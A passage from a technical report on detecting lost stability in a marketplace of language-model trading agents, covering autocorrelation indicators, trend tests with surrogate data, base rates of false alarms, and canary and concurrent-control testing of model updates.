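| 0 | 30% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 25% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 1% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 14 | −9% | 20% | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 16 | −21% | 20% | 1.01 | 1.21 |

The negative values mean that ordinary agents are adding to the excess, for instance by submitting unfilled orders again.

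Phi stays constant for ten weeks, although the ordinary agents lose two thirds of their clearing capacity in that time. The reserve postpones the collapse from week 12 to week 16, but it also shortens the warning. Phi passes 0.8 only 3.6 weeks before reaching 1, compared with about 5.2 weeks without the reserve, because only the steepest part of the decline is now visible. When phi reaches 0.8, the reserve is already fully in use. If all the reserve agents run on one model and its provider has an outage in week 13, the backlog starts to grow at once.

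The remedy is to add the reserve's share back to phi. The last column shows this sum, which rises from the first week. A real controller could not hold phi so steady, because estimating phi takes weeks, but a controller that reacted to the backlog instead would have a similar effect.

Agents can hide a decline in stability without a central controller. *Should I stay or should I go?* models human foragers who move between habitats as food becomes scarce. Moving steadies each forager's intake in the short run but shrinks the safe operating space, the range of conditions the system can withstand. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, studied deliberate control in models of a lake, a harvested population and a rangeland. They warn that continually suppressing variation over two to four years may cause harmful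 long-term changes.

A controller can also mistake a collapsed system for a healthy one. García Cantú Ros, Fluschnik and Kropp (2014), in *Variance-based control of regime shifts*, simulated a system with two stable states and a controller that increased the pressure on it whenever recent variance was low. With a window of 10 time units, the system tipped into its other state. The jump raised the variance, so the controller reduced the pressure. But once the jump left the window, the variance was low again, and the controller increased the pressure without limit. With a window of 11 units, the system tipped back and forth indefinitely, and with a window of 35 it never tipped.

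The marketplace operator could make the same mistake after most traders have left. The few remaining orders might produce a small, steady backlog, and a monitor that uses only recent variance would indicate that the market is stable.

### When people act on the warning

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do (the Lucas critique). In the marketplace, traders who expect the reserve to step in have less reason to keep spare capacity. An estimate of the reserve's effect based on its first few uses would therefore be too high once everyone relies on it.

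The operator's reactions also distort the alarm's record. Suppose 8 out of 10 alarms used to come before a collapse. The operator now responds to each alarm and prevents 6 of the 8 collapses that would otherwise follow. The new record shows 2 collapses after 10 alarms, and an analyst who recalibrated the alarm on it would conclude that a high phi is mostly harmless. If the operator then raised the alarm threshold, the collapses they had been preventing would start to happen again.

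Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for forecasts that change what they forecast. Suppose a backlog would peak at 1,300 orders each day if nobody reacted to the forecast. For every two orders forecast above 1,000, agents hold back one, so a forecast of 1,300 leads to a peak of 1,150. If the operator forecasts 1,150 the next day, the peak is 1,225. If each day's forecast is the previous day's peak, the forecasts settle at 1,200, the only forecast that is still correct after agents react to it.

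The forecasts settle because agents adjust by less than one order for each order of change in the forecast. If agents held back 1.2 orders for every order forecast above 1,000, and submitted 1.2 extra for every order below it, a forecast of 1,300 would lead to a peak of 940, and a forecast of 940 to a peak of 1,372. The swings would keep growing, and the forecasts would have destabilised the marketplace. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, repeated retraining converges if the model's predictions affect the data weakly enough.

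A public alarm about phi could be just as risky. If agents withdraw from the marketplace in response, those that remain take longer to clear the backlog and phi rises further.

### Conditions that change too fast to follow

In rate-induced tipping, a stable state exists at every moment, but it moves too fast for the system to keep up. The system would return to that state if conditions stopped changing soon enough. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple climate model in which two parameters shift together. The temperature follows its moving equilibrium at a rate of 0.16 but departs from it at 0.18, just above the critical rate of about 0.175.

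A small calculation shows how this could happen in the marketplace. Suppose demand is rising, so that the usual backlog grows by v orders an hour. Each hour the agents close 30% of the gap between the actual backlog and the usual one, and then the usual backlog moves again:

new gap = 0.7 · old gap + v

The gap levels off at v/0.3. Suppose the agents can handle a gap of up to 300 orders, and the marketplace fails beyond that. The critical speed is then 0.3 · 300 = 90 orders an hour. If the usual backlog rises by 700 orders over a day, or about 29 an hour, the gap stays below 100. If it rises by the same 700 orders in seven hours, the gap passes 300 in the seventh hour.

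Since phi stays at 0.7 throughout, the operator needs to know the largest gap that agents can handle and how fast conditions are changing. Planned changes, such as a fee cut that will attract new traders, are the easiest to make safe, because the operator can spread them over more time.

### Less warning when conditions change quickly

The speed of change also matters before an ordinary bifurcation. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated a wire mesh inside a one-metre air duct. When they raised the power in slow steps, loud oscillations began at about 600 watts. They then raised the voltage continuously at different speeds and measured the air pressure 10,000 times a second.

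Lag-1 autocorrelation and the Hurst exponent both gave warnings well before the oscillations began. Variance rose only as the oscillations began. The faster the voltage increased, the less warning time the first two indicators gave, following an inverse power law, and Pavithran and Sujith conclude that very fast changes may leave no time to act. Fast changes in the duct left little time but plenty of data. At 120 millivolts a second, raising the voltage by one volt takes about eight seconds but still produces 83,000 readings. The marketplace, with one reading an hour, would run short of both time and data.

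The faster the voltage rose, the further the power went past the bifurcation before the oscillations appeared. At 120 millivolts a second, they began about 470 watts past it. In the fastest runs, they began only after the power had stopped rising. An operator who increases the load quickly and sees a steady backlog therefore can't be sure that the new load is safe until it has stayed constant for a while.

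A sudden change can also come from another system. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note that parts of a system can respond to the same pressure at different times and trigger one another in a cascade. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) studied a slow system that drives a faster one. If the faster system tips while the slow one is tipping, any warning typically lasts only about as long as the slow system takes to tip. For example, if a large supplier of orders fails over three days and takes the marketplace down with it, the operator gets at most about 72 hourly readings of warning, so it would be better to monitor the supplier.

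### What to record

Clements and Ozgul advise using a trait only if there is a theoretical reason to expect it to respond to the pressure in question. For trading agents under a growing load, an operator could record:

- **Behaviour:** how long each agent takes per order, how much it reasons and how many tools it calls first, and what share of its orders it cancels or resubmits. The operator should compare the same agents on the same model version, so that arrivals and updates don't look like adaptation.
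- **Control effort:** the share of the backlog that the reserve clears, along with every manual intervention and temporary limit on new orders.
- **Warnings:** each alarm or published forecast, who saw it and what they did next.
- **Speed of change:** how fast demand and other conditions are moving, as well as their current level.

These records can also help the operator decide when to withdraw the reserve. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* (Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard, 2019) found that signals from traits and abundance together gave the best predictions of when overexploited fish stocks would recover.

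The operator can check the hidden margin directly by switching the reserve off during a surge. In week 10 of the example, about 350 of 1,000 excess orders would remain after ten hours without the reserve, compared with about 30 with it. With hourly shocks of 50 orders and a phi of 0.9, the backlog's normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 115 orders, so one test would probably reveal the problem. By week 14 the test would be dangerous, because the 1,000 orders would grow to about 2,400 in ten hours. The best time to run the test is while the controller is still using little of the reserve.

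## Testing whether an upward trend in an indicator is real

An operator who sees an indicator climb has to decide whether chance could explain the rise. Most published warnings rely on Kendall's tau, the rank correlation between the indicator and time. Tau is the number of pairs of estimates in which the later one is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If five successive estimates of phi are 0.70, 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.75, the later estimate is higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

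### Why overlapping windows drift

If n estimates were independent and nothing was changing, tau would be close to normally distributed around zero with variance

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

A 45-day record of the marketplace yields 541 estimates from 540-hour windows, and for that many estimates the formula gives tau a standard deviation of 0.029. A tau of 0.3 would then be about ten standard deviations from zero.

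But neighbouring windows share all but one of their readings, so the estimates are far from independent. Because this window is half as long as the record, each reading either enters once or leaves once, and its effect on the estimate is never reversed. The indicator therefore moves almost like a random walk, and random walks drift a long way in one direction by chance. For a long random walk the variance of tau is 17/72, so the standard deviation is 0.49, about 17 times the value for independent estimates. A tau of 0.7 is then only 1.4 standard deviations from zero. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, show a simulated population with constant stability whose autocorrelation rose by chance with a tau of 0.7.

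The indicator drifts less with a shorter window, because a reading that raises it on entering the window lowers it again on leaving, which happens sooner. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020) found in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* that a τ value higher than 90% of chance results when the window is 5% of the record is higher than only 60% of them when the window is half the record.

### The dispute over Mann-Kendall tests

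The Mann-Kendall test compares tau with the normal distribution above. Chen and colleagues recommended a modified version, by Hamed and Rao, that allows for autocorrelation. It multiplies the variance by

1 + 2/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)) · sum of (n − i)(n − i − 1)(n − i − 2) · rho(i)

where rho(i) is the autocorrelation of the estimates' ranks at lag i, and the sum runs over all lags. In a simulated harvested population, the modified distribution came close to the true one. The attraction was speed, since the test needs only the one record and no simulations.

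Gamot, Thibeau--Sutre and Van Dooren (2026), in *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions*, reached the opposite conclusion. They simulated systems near several kinds of bifurcation but held every parameter fixed, so any warning was false. With a window half the length of the record, the modified Mann-Kendall tests gave false positives more than 50% of the time at a nominal 5% level. The rate was still too high when the window was 5% of the record. Moving the window in larger steps reduced the rate, but not to 5%. It also left fewer estimates to test, with just 11 from a half-length window moved in steps of 5% of the record.

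Much of the disagreement comes from the settings. Chen and colleagues found a good match in an example with a window of 100 in a record of 12,000 observations, less than 1% of the record's length. Gamot and colleagues used records of 100 readings and the recommended software settings, which correct for autocorrelation at no more than three lags. But a window half the length of such a record makes estimates up to 50 steps apart correlated. Including every lag would help, but one record gives a poor estimate of correlations that last for half its length. With wide windows, values of tau also concentrate near both ends of its range instead of around zero, as the test assumes.

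For the marketplace, simulation is clearly a better choice than the Mann-Kendall test because the windows are long compared with any stretch between large updates. Speed is no reason to prefer Mann-Kendall, since a computer can simulate a thousand 45-day records in seconds.

### Testing against surrogate data

Surrogate data are artificial series generated under the assumption that nothing is changing. The usual procedure is as follows.

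1. Remove the trend and cycles from the real record, estimate phi in each window, and compute tau.
2. Fit a stationary model to what is left after removing the trend and cycles. The simplest has one phi and one shock size for the whole record.
3. Simulate 1,000 records of the same length from this model. Add the fitted trend and cycles back, and delete the hours that are missing from the real record.
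4. Put every simulated record through the same detrending, the same windows and the same estimator, and compute its tau.
5. Count how many simulated taus are at least as high as the real one. If 30 are, the p-value is 0.03.

Step 4 makes the test fair because the simulated indicators then drift for the same reasons as the real one. Shuffling the readings would not work because it destroys their autocorrelation, which would be present even if the marketplace were not changing.

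There are other ways to generate the series. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) used phase randomisation in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*. This method splits the record into waves, keeps the size of each wave and shifts its timing at random. Du Plessis and colleagues also list block bootstrapping, which reassembles the record from randomly chosen stretches. They note that a model with two lags may be better when the data have gaps.

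A low p-value means only that the fitted stationary model would rarely produce such a trend. Chen and colleagues warn that a p-value of 0.1% does not mean that a transition is 99.9% likely.

### A null model that includes turnover

The stationary model fitted in step 2 is the null model, the one being tested for rejection. It assumes that no agents are updated, no new agents arrive and the counting method stays the same. A change in any of these can therefore cause a rejection even if the agents recover from disturbances exactly as before.

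Suppose phi stays at 0.7 for 45 days. In the second half, updates make the usual backlog alternate between two levels one standard deviation apart, and the operator removes only each window's mean. The estimate of phi rises from 0.70 in the first window to 0.76 in the second. A test comparing the two windows, calibrated with ordinary surrogates to a 5% false-alarm rate, would show a significant rise about 40% of the time.

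Rietkerk and colleagues demonstrate the same weakness with pure noise. They averaged simulated series that shared one signal but had separate measurement noise, and increased the number of series over time, up to 30. Averaging more series cancelled more of the measurement noise, so autocorrelation rose, and the rise was significant in the surrogate test (P < 0.01). A marketplace that reports its average backlog per endpoint while endpoints are joining could produce the same false warning.

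A better null model replays the marketplace's actual history with recovery held constant. Sort the agents into groups, and let each group g have its own queue:

x_g(t+1) = phi_g · x_g(t) + sigma_g(t) · noise

The shock size sigma_g(t) may change at every update, but phi_g stays constant over the whole record, even when a new model version replaces an old one.

1. Take from the inventory the date of every update, arrival, departure and change in counting, with the order volume involved.
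2. Fit a usual backlog and shock sizes for each version segment, and one bias-corrected phi for each group.
3. Simulate 1,000 records with the real calendar. Groups enter and leave when they really did, levels and shock sizes switch on the recorded dates, and counting errors change when the counting method did. Shocks should be correlated between groups as they are in the data.
4. Add unrecorded breaks at random times, as often as the change-point search suggests.
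5. In each simulation, draw the fitted values from their range of uncertainty instead of treating them as exact.
6. Analyse every simulated record exactly as the real one, including any division into segments.

A rise that this model rarely produces is evidence that recovery itself has slowed, whether through an update or through gradual erosion.

The operator should also run a version in which the mix of agents stays as it was at the start. If the observed rise is unusual in that version but ordinary in the one that replays the actual changes in the mix, those changes are enough to explain the rise. The marketplace may still be in danger, since a new mix can be less stable.

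The richer null model makes real declines harder to detect, and simulation can show by how much. Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model with constant stability and a model steadily approaching a fold to each of three records, then simulated 500 series from each fitted model. They compared a test for a rising trend in variance, measured by tau, with a test that fitted both models to each series and compared how probable the data were under each. The table gives the share of approaching collapses that each test detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

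| Record | Readings | Trend in variance | Comparison of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the two real records, the trend in variance did no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time. The 100% for the model comparison is a best case, because the test series came from the same models it was comparing. Still, the result suggests replacing tau in the marketplace with a comparison between the turnover null and the same model with a steady slope in phi.

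More data also help. When Chen and colleagues simulated 400 populations approaching collapse, the distribution of tau was clearly shifted towards positive values with 2,000 or more readings, but almost symmetric around zero with 200 readings.

### Many indicators and repeated tests

An operator who tries nine combinations of settings for each of two indicators, variance and phi, runs 18 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm 60% of the time. Because the tests overlap, the true figure is lower, but nobody can calculate it from a formula.

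The surrogates also correct for running 18 tests. The analyst runs all 18 on each simulated record and keeps the smallest p-value. The real record's smallest p-value counts as significant only if fewer than 5% of the simulated records have one at least as low. The same method works for an operator who repeats the test every week. The operator simulates year-long records, applies the weekly test throughout each one, and chooses a threshold that only 5% of them ever cross.

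If 100 stable endpoints are tested separately, about five should show a significant rise by chance. Ten or more would be convincing evidence of a real change if the endpoints were independent, but it takes about 30 if shared shocks leave only as much information as ten independent endpoints would provide. Rietkerk and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated climate. Autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface between the years 1120 and 1270, which include a very large volcanic eruption. Because the eruption affected many places at once, chance could easily have produced a rise over that much of the surface. The threshold for evidence of a real change was 30% of the surface, compared with 13% in a period with only weak eruptions.

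### Studying only systems that collapsed

Historical evidence for stability indicators often comes from records that researchers chose because they ended in a sudden change. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested the effect of this selection. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and kept all its parameters constant. In 266 runs, the population still collapsed by chance. For the 500 readings before each collapse, they computed tau for variance and autocorrelation, using windows half that length.

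Both indicators tended to rise before these collapses, more than they did in runs of the same model overall. A healthy population always tends to return to its usual size, so it can reach the threshold only through a quick series of losses. Such a series makes neighbouring readings alike and the variance large. If it fills enough of the last windows, the indicators climb even though recovery has not slowed. Fitting a model of an approaching fold gave no sign of declining stability in any of the 266 runs, although Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that such models are immune to the bias.

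The title refers to a legal error. A prosecutor shows that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, and the jury concludes that the defendant is very unlikely to be innocent. The conclusion doesn't follow, because in a city of millions several innocent people may match. Chance collapses are also rare, but someone who searches history for collapses will find them.

Selection also makes detection rates hard to interpret. For example, *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports critical slowing down in 88.2% of students before they dropped out. The signal's usefulness depends on how often it also appears in students who stayed. If it appeared in 80% of them, it would hardly change a student's estimated risk of dropping out.

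The marketplace operator should therefore analyse quiet periods as carefully as failures. For each stretch of data that ended in a failure, it should pick several stretches of the same length that did not, and analyse them all with the same settings.

### False alarms for every true one

Most of a test's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is right. Suppose the marketplace is losing stability in 2% of 45-day periods, and the operator's test detects 80% of these declines with a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 periods there are 20 declines, and the test detects 16 of them. The other 980 periods produce 49 false alarms, about three for every true one.

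With the 40% false-alarm rate from the example of unmodelled updates, the test would raise 392 false alarms, or about 20 for each true one even if it caught all 20 declines. Cutting the rate to 1% while still detecting 80% of declines would lower the ratio to 0.6 false alarms per true one, but each window would need about 870 readings, or 73 days for the pair.

Du Plessis and colleagues describe a score called informedness, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The score does not depend on how common collapses are, so an operator also needs that base rate to judge what share of alarms are real. The first test above scores 0.75 out of 1, but only a quarter of its alarms are real.

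An alarm that is right one time in four is worth acting on if the action would prevent a loss more than four times its cost. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that an action that costs nothing needs no warning. They also insist that a warning include a time limit, because nobody can disprove a warning of collapse at an unspecified date.

The probability of a tipping point after a significant trend depends on both the base rate and how likely the trend is under each possible explanation. Rietkerk and colleagues give a hypothetical example with a simple ocean model, in which tau is 0.3 and significant at the 5% level against stationary noise. They compare two explanations, an approaching tipping point and a smooth, reversible change. A tau of 0.3 is about five times as likely under the smooth change, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.191 for tipping. If experts had put the odds of a tipping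 point at one to two beforehand, the new odds are 0.5 · 0.191 = 0.0955. The statistically significant warning has therefore lowered the probability of tipping from 33% to 8.7%.

### How warnings have fared in practice

Researchers can't yet estimate a false-alarm rate from the climate record, because the past changes they study are known to have happened and the collapses they forecast lie in the future. Rietkerk and colleagues' review gives reasons for caution about both the signals and the tipping points. For example, the ocean data set EN4.2.1 fills places without measurements with the average for 1971 to 2000, so variance and autocorrelation can rise simply because later decades have more measurements. In a search of complex climate models, only a minority showed abrupt shifts in any given part of the climate. The review still calls for immediate climate action, since the possible damage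 is large even if the warnings are uncertain.

Honey bees offer a fairer test, because some of the colonies survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten hives in northern Italy from August to November 2018. Five were infested with the mite *Varroa destructor*, and four of these collapsed. The other five were treated for mites, and all survived. Sensors measured the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers computed each indicator at each point in time using only the data available by then, as a beekeeper would have to, and measured its trend with tau.

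The table gives each indicator's AUC for telling collapsing colonies from surviving ones by their trends, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With ten hives, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.19, so even the best value in the table is compatible with guessing. The study makes a near-perfect indicator unlikely but cannot rule out a moderately useful one.

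All ten hives cooled in autumn, whether or not they were dying. Proverbio and colleagues chose the best threshold for mean temperature and recorded an alarm when a hive stayed past it for at least five days. With daily averages, the alarm went off in all six hives that survived but in only two of the four that collapsed. With 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten.

Their simulations suggest why variance and autocorrelation did badly. In a standard model of a colony, where rising deaths among foraging bees lead to a bifurcation, one year of data gave no lasting significant signal however often the researchers sampled it. Reliable trends took about 1,600 days, which is too long to be useful to beekeepers even if the theory is right about bees.

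Nobody appears to have published a test of these indicators on a deployed population of language-model agents. The closest evidence is the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, in which communities nearer to collapse had higher autocorrelation. In a further condition, where about half the agents had a prompt to reject tradition, autocorrelation fell to 0.958 and the gap to the collapse threshold widened to 21.4 agents. All four conditions rank in the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But this compares separate communities, using only runs that did not collapse, so it doesn't show that autocorrelation rises within one community before it collapses, or how often it rises in communities that don't collapse.

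A live test of the false-alarm rate would need data from many marketplaces. Measuring a 5% rate to within three percentage points takes about 200 quiet periods. One marketplace has eight 45-day periods a year, so it would need 25 years, during which nearly all of its models and agents would change. Until operators pool records from many marketplaces, they will have to estimate false-alarm rates by simulation, and the accuracy of those estimates will depend on the null model they simulate.

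## Comparing with concurrent controls instead of the past

Nearly every test so far compares the marketplace with its own past. Companies that change their software many times a day often give the new version to a small share of users or machines, called the canary, and compare them with a control group running the old version at the same time.

Google's *Canarying Releases* calls before-and-after comparison risky because time is one of the biggest causes of change in most metrics. An engineer checking a Monday release, for instance, may be comparing a working day with a Sunday. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports on Microsoft, which ran over ten thousand controlled experiments and rollouts a year. Watching a metric over time reliably revealed only large changes, such as 10% or more, while a concurrent control often revealed changes below 1%. These figures come from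 the team's experience, not from a formal comparison of the two methods.

### Choosing the two groups

Microsoft's older rollouts went first to employees and volunteers, who were not typical users. If the marketplace operator let owners volunteer for a new model, the keenest owners might sign up, and their agents might be quicker on any model. Random assignment prevents such differences between owners from biasing the comparison.

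The control group should also be newly started. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes tests at Netflix in which the control is a copy of the previous version. Recently started programs can behave differently from ones that have run for weeks. For example, trading agents that restart on a new model may lose their memories, so the operator should restart an equal number on the old model at the same hour. Otherwise the test measures the effect of restarting as well as that of the model.

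### What shared shocks are worth

Suppose each group has its own queue and receives a similar stream of orders. Let V be the variance of each group's backlog and rho the correlation between the two. The variance of the difference is

V + V − 2 · rho · V = 2V · (1 − rho)

For two separate periods, rho is about 0 and the variance of the difference is 2V. If the groups run at the same time and the same surges affect both, rho might be 0.9, which reduces the variance to 0.2V. Detecting a given difference in the usual backlog then takes a tenth as many readings.

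The gain for phi is slightly smaller, because the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of only about 0.8. Detecting a difference between a phi of 0.7 and a phi of 0.8 takes about 120 hourly readings from each group. Both groups are measured at the same time, so the test lasts five days instead of 45.

Small groups lose much of this advantage because shocks specific to each agent average out less. If rho is 0.9 between two groups of 500 agents, it is about 0.47 between two groups of 50, and the same test takes about 420 hours. A small canary limits the damage from a bad model, but detecting the problem takes longer.

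### A test that allows repeated looks

Engineers want to stop a bad release early, so they check the results repeatedly. An ordinary test set to a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if they check once. With ten evenly spaced checks, the rate is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues saw developers at Netflix checking repeatedly and replaced the ordinary tests with a sequential test, which keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often they check.

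For the marketplace, the measurement could be how long each order waits. The test would go as follows.

1. For each group, plot the share of orders filled within each waiting time.
2. Draw a band around each curve. The bands are wide enough that, with 99% probability, both true curves stay inside them for the whole test.
3. Stop and reject the new version as soon as the bands fail to overlap at any waiting time.
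4. Stop and accept it once the bands rule out any difference larger than a tolerance chosen in advance.

With n readings in a group, the band extends above and below the curve by

0.85 · sqrt((log(log(e · n)) + 0.8 · log(1612/a))/n)

where a is half the total false-alarm rate, because there are two groups. For a total rate of 1% and 1,000 readings per group, this is 9.4 percentage points. A band for a single look would be 5.5 points, so unlimited looks cost about three times as many readings for the same precision.

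Comparing whole curves also catches problems that an average would miss. For example, a new trading model might fill most orders slightly faster but leave a few waiting for days.

In one Netflix experiment, the new version increased the delay before a video started, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some videos from playing, and the sequential test detected it after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. They chose these two cases as illustrations, and Netflix has far more events per second than most agent populations.

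The bands also assume independent readings, but thousands of orders handled by the same 50 agents are not independent. If the operator uses one average waiting time per agent, the bands for groups of 50 don't separate until the curves differ by 82 percentage points. With groups of 500, the required difference falls to 26 points. Adjusting for differences that existed before the test can help. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) found that such an adjustment clearly shortened a Netflix canary test with devices as the units. The marketplace operator could adjust for each agent's speed in the previous week.

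### Metrics and the rule for rolling back

Google recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen metrics, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. It suggests starting with a small canary and the clearest signs of failure, such as crashes, then enlarging the canary and adding subtler metrics. It lists queue depth among the metrics that may need more time or a larger canary, and the marketplace's backlog is a queue. The operator could therefore begin with failed and resubmitted orders and leave phi for later stages.

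The monitoring system must report each group separately. If 5% of traffic goes to a canary that fails 20% of requests, the overall error rate is only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. Each metric's window must also be no longer than the canary has been running, because a two-day canary would barely affect phi computed over 540 hours.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an automated service at Google that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It needs at least five minutes of data and returns a pass or fail. One failed check fails the whole evaluation, and the rollout tool can then reverse the change or alert a person. The service tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, so it can pass a canary when both are doing badly.

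The service also learns from past verdicts which failures are normal for each program. If someone keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually classifies the bad behaviour as normal. Davidovič and Beyer believe that the service has prevented hundreds of serious outages, though they say its impact is very hard to measure.

The rule should also state how long to keep watching. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of an update, but one became detectable only after more than 32 hours. The system therefore checks both the hour after each update and a 30-day window. In eight months it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. About one in 13 of its decisions to stop an update was wrong. Li and colleagues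 also warn that local checks miss faults that are minor in any one place but severe across a whole region.

Canaries also work for changes to data. Amados (2026), in *The Data Canary*, describes how Netflix tests changes to its catalogue information on live traffic and finds problems in under ten minutes. A marketplace could test changes to a shared instruction file the same way, by first sending the new text to a random subset of agents.

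### Canaries for model updates

A hosted model complicates this because the operator may not control when it changes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that model users write down what their application requires, test each kind of risk separately, and block an update that fails any test. They tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed mostly stable between versions, but tasks that required a strict output format often broke.

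The trial was small and manual, and Chishti and colleagues set their pass marks by intuition. The tests examine one model at a time, so a model could pass them and still make a market of 1,000 agents unstable. It is sensible to run them before a canary, but they can't replace it.

A concurrent control is possible only while the old version remains available. If a provider redirects an alias to a new version, every endpoint that uses the alias changes at once, leaving no control. To prepare for this, an operator can keep a randomly chosen group of agents on a dated snapshot or a self-hosted open-weight model. The snapshot is the weaker choice because its provider may change the infrastructure around it.

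### When the canary affects the control

Canary tests assume that the control behaves as it would without the canary. Agents that trade with one another violate this assumption. APNIC's *Reducing bias of networking A/B tests* (2022) describes the same problem in networks, where a change that lengthens a queue also delays the control's traffic.

Netflix measured this effect when it capped video quality to reduce congestion. It capped 5% of sessions on one network link and 95% on a second link that had performed identically before the experiment. Slides from the IRTF, an internet research organisation, give throughput as a percentage of that for uncapped sessions on the first link.

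| Link | Uncapped sessions | Capped sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of sessions capped | 100% | 96% |
| 95% of sessions capped | 117% | 112% |

Capping nearly all sessions raised throughput by 12% because it eased congestion for every session, including the uncapped ones. A standard comparison on either link would wrongly suggest that capping slightly reduces throughput.

In an agent population, the error can hide an instability. Suppose a new model watches other agents' orders and copies their moves, and all agents share one backlog. Let a be the share of agents that use it, and let

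phi = 0.7 + 0.35 · a

| Share on the new model | phi |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 |
| 29% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 86% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.05 |

At 5% adoption, the canary and the control face the same backlog, so comparing their backlogs shows no difference. The whole marketplace has slowed by less than 0.02, and detecting that slowdown from hourly readings would take more than two years of data before the change and as much after it. The canary passes, the operator approves the model for everyone, and the marketplace becomes unstable when adoption reaches 86%.

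Google advises checking absolute limits as well as the difference between groups, because canary and control can deteriorate together. Checking absolute limits helps at 50% adoption but not at 5%.

### Testing at high adoption

The operator can raise adoption in steps, measure phi at each step, and extrapolate to 100%. The table shows how precise the forecast would be with 540 hourly readings at zero adoption and 540 at the highest step, assuming phi changes linearly with adoption.

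| Highest adoption tested | Standard error of the forecast for 100% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.05 |

Even after a test at 50%, the forecast is 1.05 give or take 0.10, so the operator can't be sure that full adoption would be unstable. The forecast is worse if the relationship is curved. If phi were 0.7 + 0.35 · a², it would be 0.79 at half adoption. A straight line from 0.7 at zero adoption through that point predicts a safe 0.875 at full adoption, although the true value is still 1.05. Pausing when phi reaches 0.8 is safer than trusting the forecast. Each step also takes weeks, during which owners may switch models on their own and change the adoption rate.

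The operator can test full adoption immediately with a replica market, running one market entirely on the old model and the other entirely on the new one. At phi = 1.05, an excess of 100 orders would grow to 322 in a day, so the problem would soon be obvious. The replica needs its own agents and enough orders to keep them busy. Copying the real market's orders into it takes fewer resources, but copied orders don't react to the replica's agents. If the instability depends on traders responding to one another, copying removes part of the feedback that causes it. Google gives a similar warning about copying live traffic to a test system that stores information between requests.

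If the marketplace already consists of communities that trade mostly among themselves, the operator can randomly assign whole communities to one model or the other. The two network links were a small version of this design. The number of communities then matters more than the number of agents. With five communities per model, 540 hours of data and natural differences in phi of about 0.05 between communities, the operator could detect an average rise of about 0.1. Trade between communities weakens the test. If a fifth of each community's trading is with communities on the other model, and the effect depends on the mix of trading partners, phi would be about 0.98 in the new-model communities and 0.77 in the others, so the new model would look slow but stable.

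Alternating periods avoid dividing the market by having all agents use the old model on some days and the new one on others, in random order. The operator needs the power to switch every agent's model, which it is unlikely to have when agents have independent owners. Orders left over from one day also affect the next. After an unstable day, the old model would clear the extra 322 orders in about 16 hours, so the backlog might look acceptable over a month even if the new model is unstable. The operator therefore has to estimate phi separately for each model. One-day periods would also miss any fault that takes longer to develop, such as the Azure fault that appeared after 32 hours or a change in strategy that agents learn over weeks.

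A reasonable order is to run a small canary to find obvious faults, test full adoption in a replica, and then raise adoption in steps with a rollback ready. The replica test can reveal a serious instability before it affects real traders, and raising adoption in steps can reveal some problems the replica doesn't reproduce.

### Measuring recovery with small disturbances

The operator can also create a disturbance, instead of waiting for one, by adding a known number of orders. Half of the excess should be gone after 1.9 hours if phi = 0.7 and after 3.1 hours if phi = 0.8.

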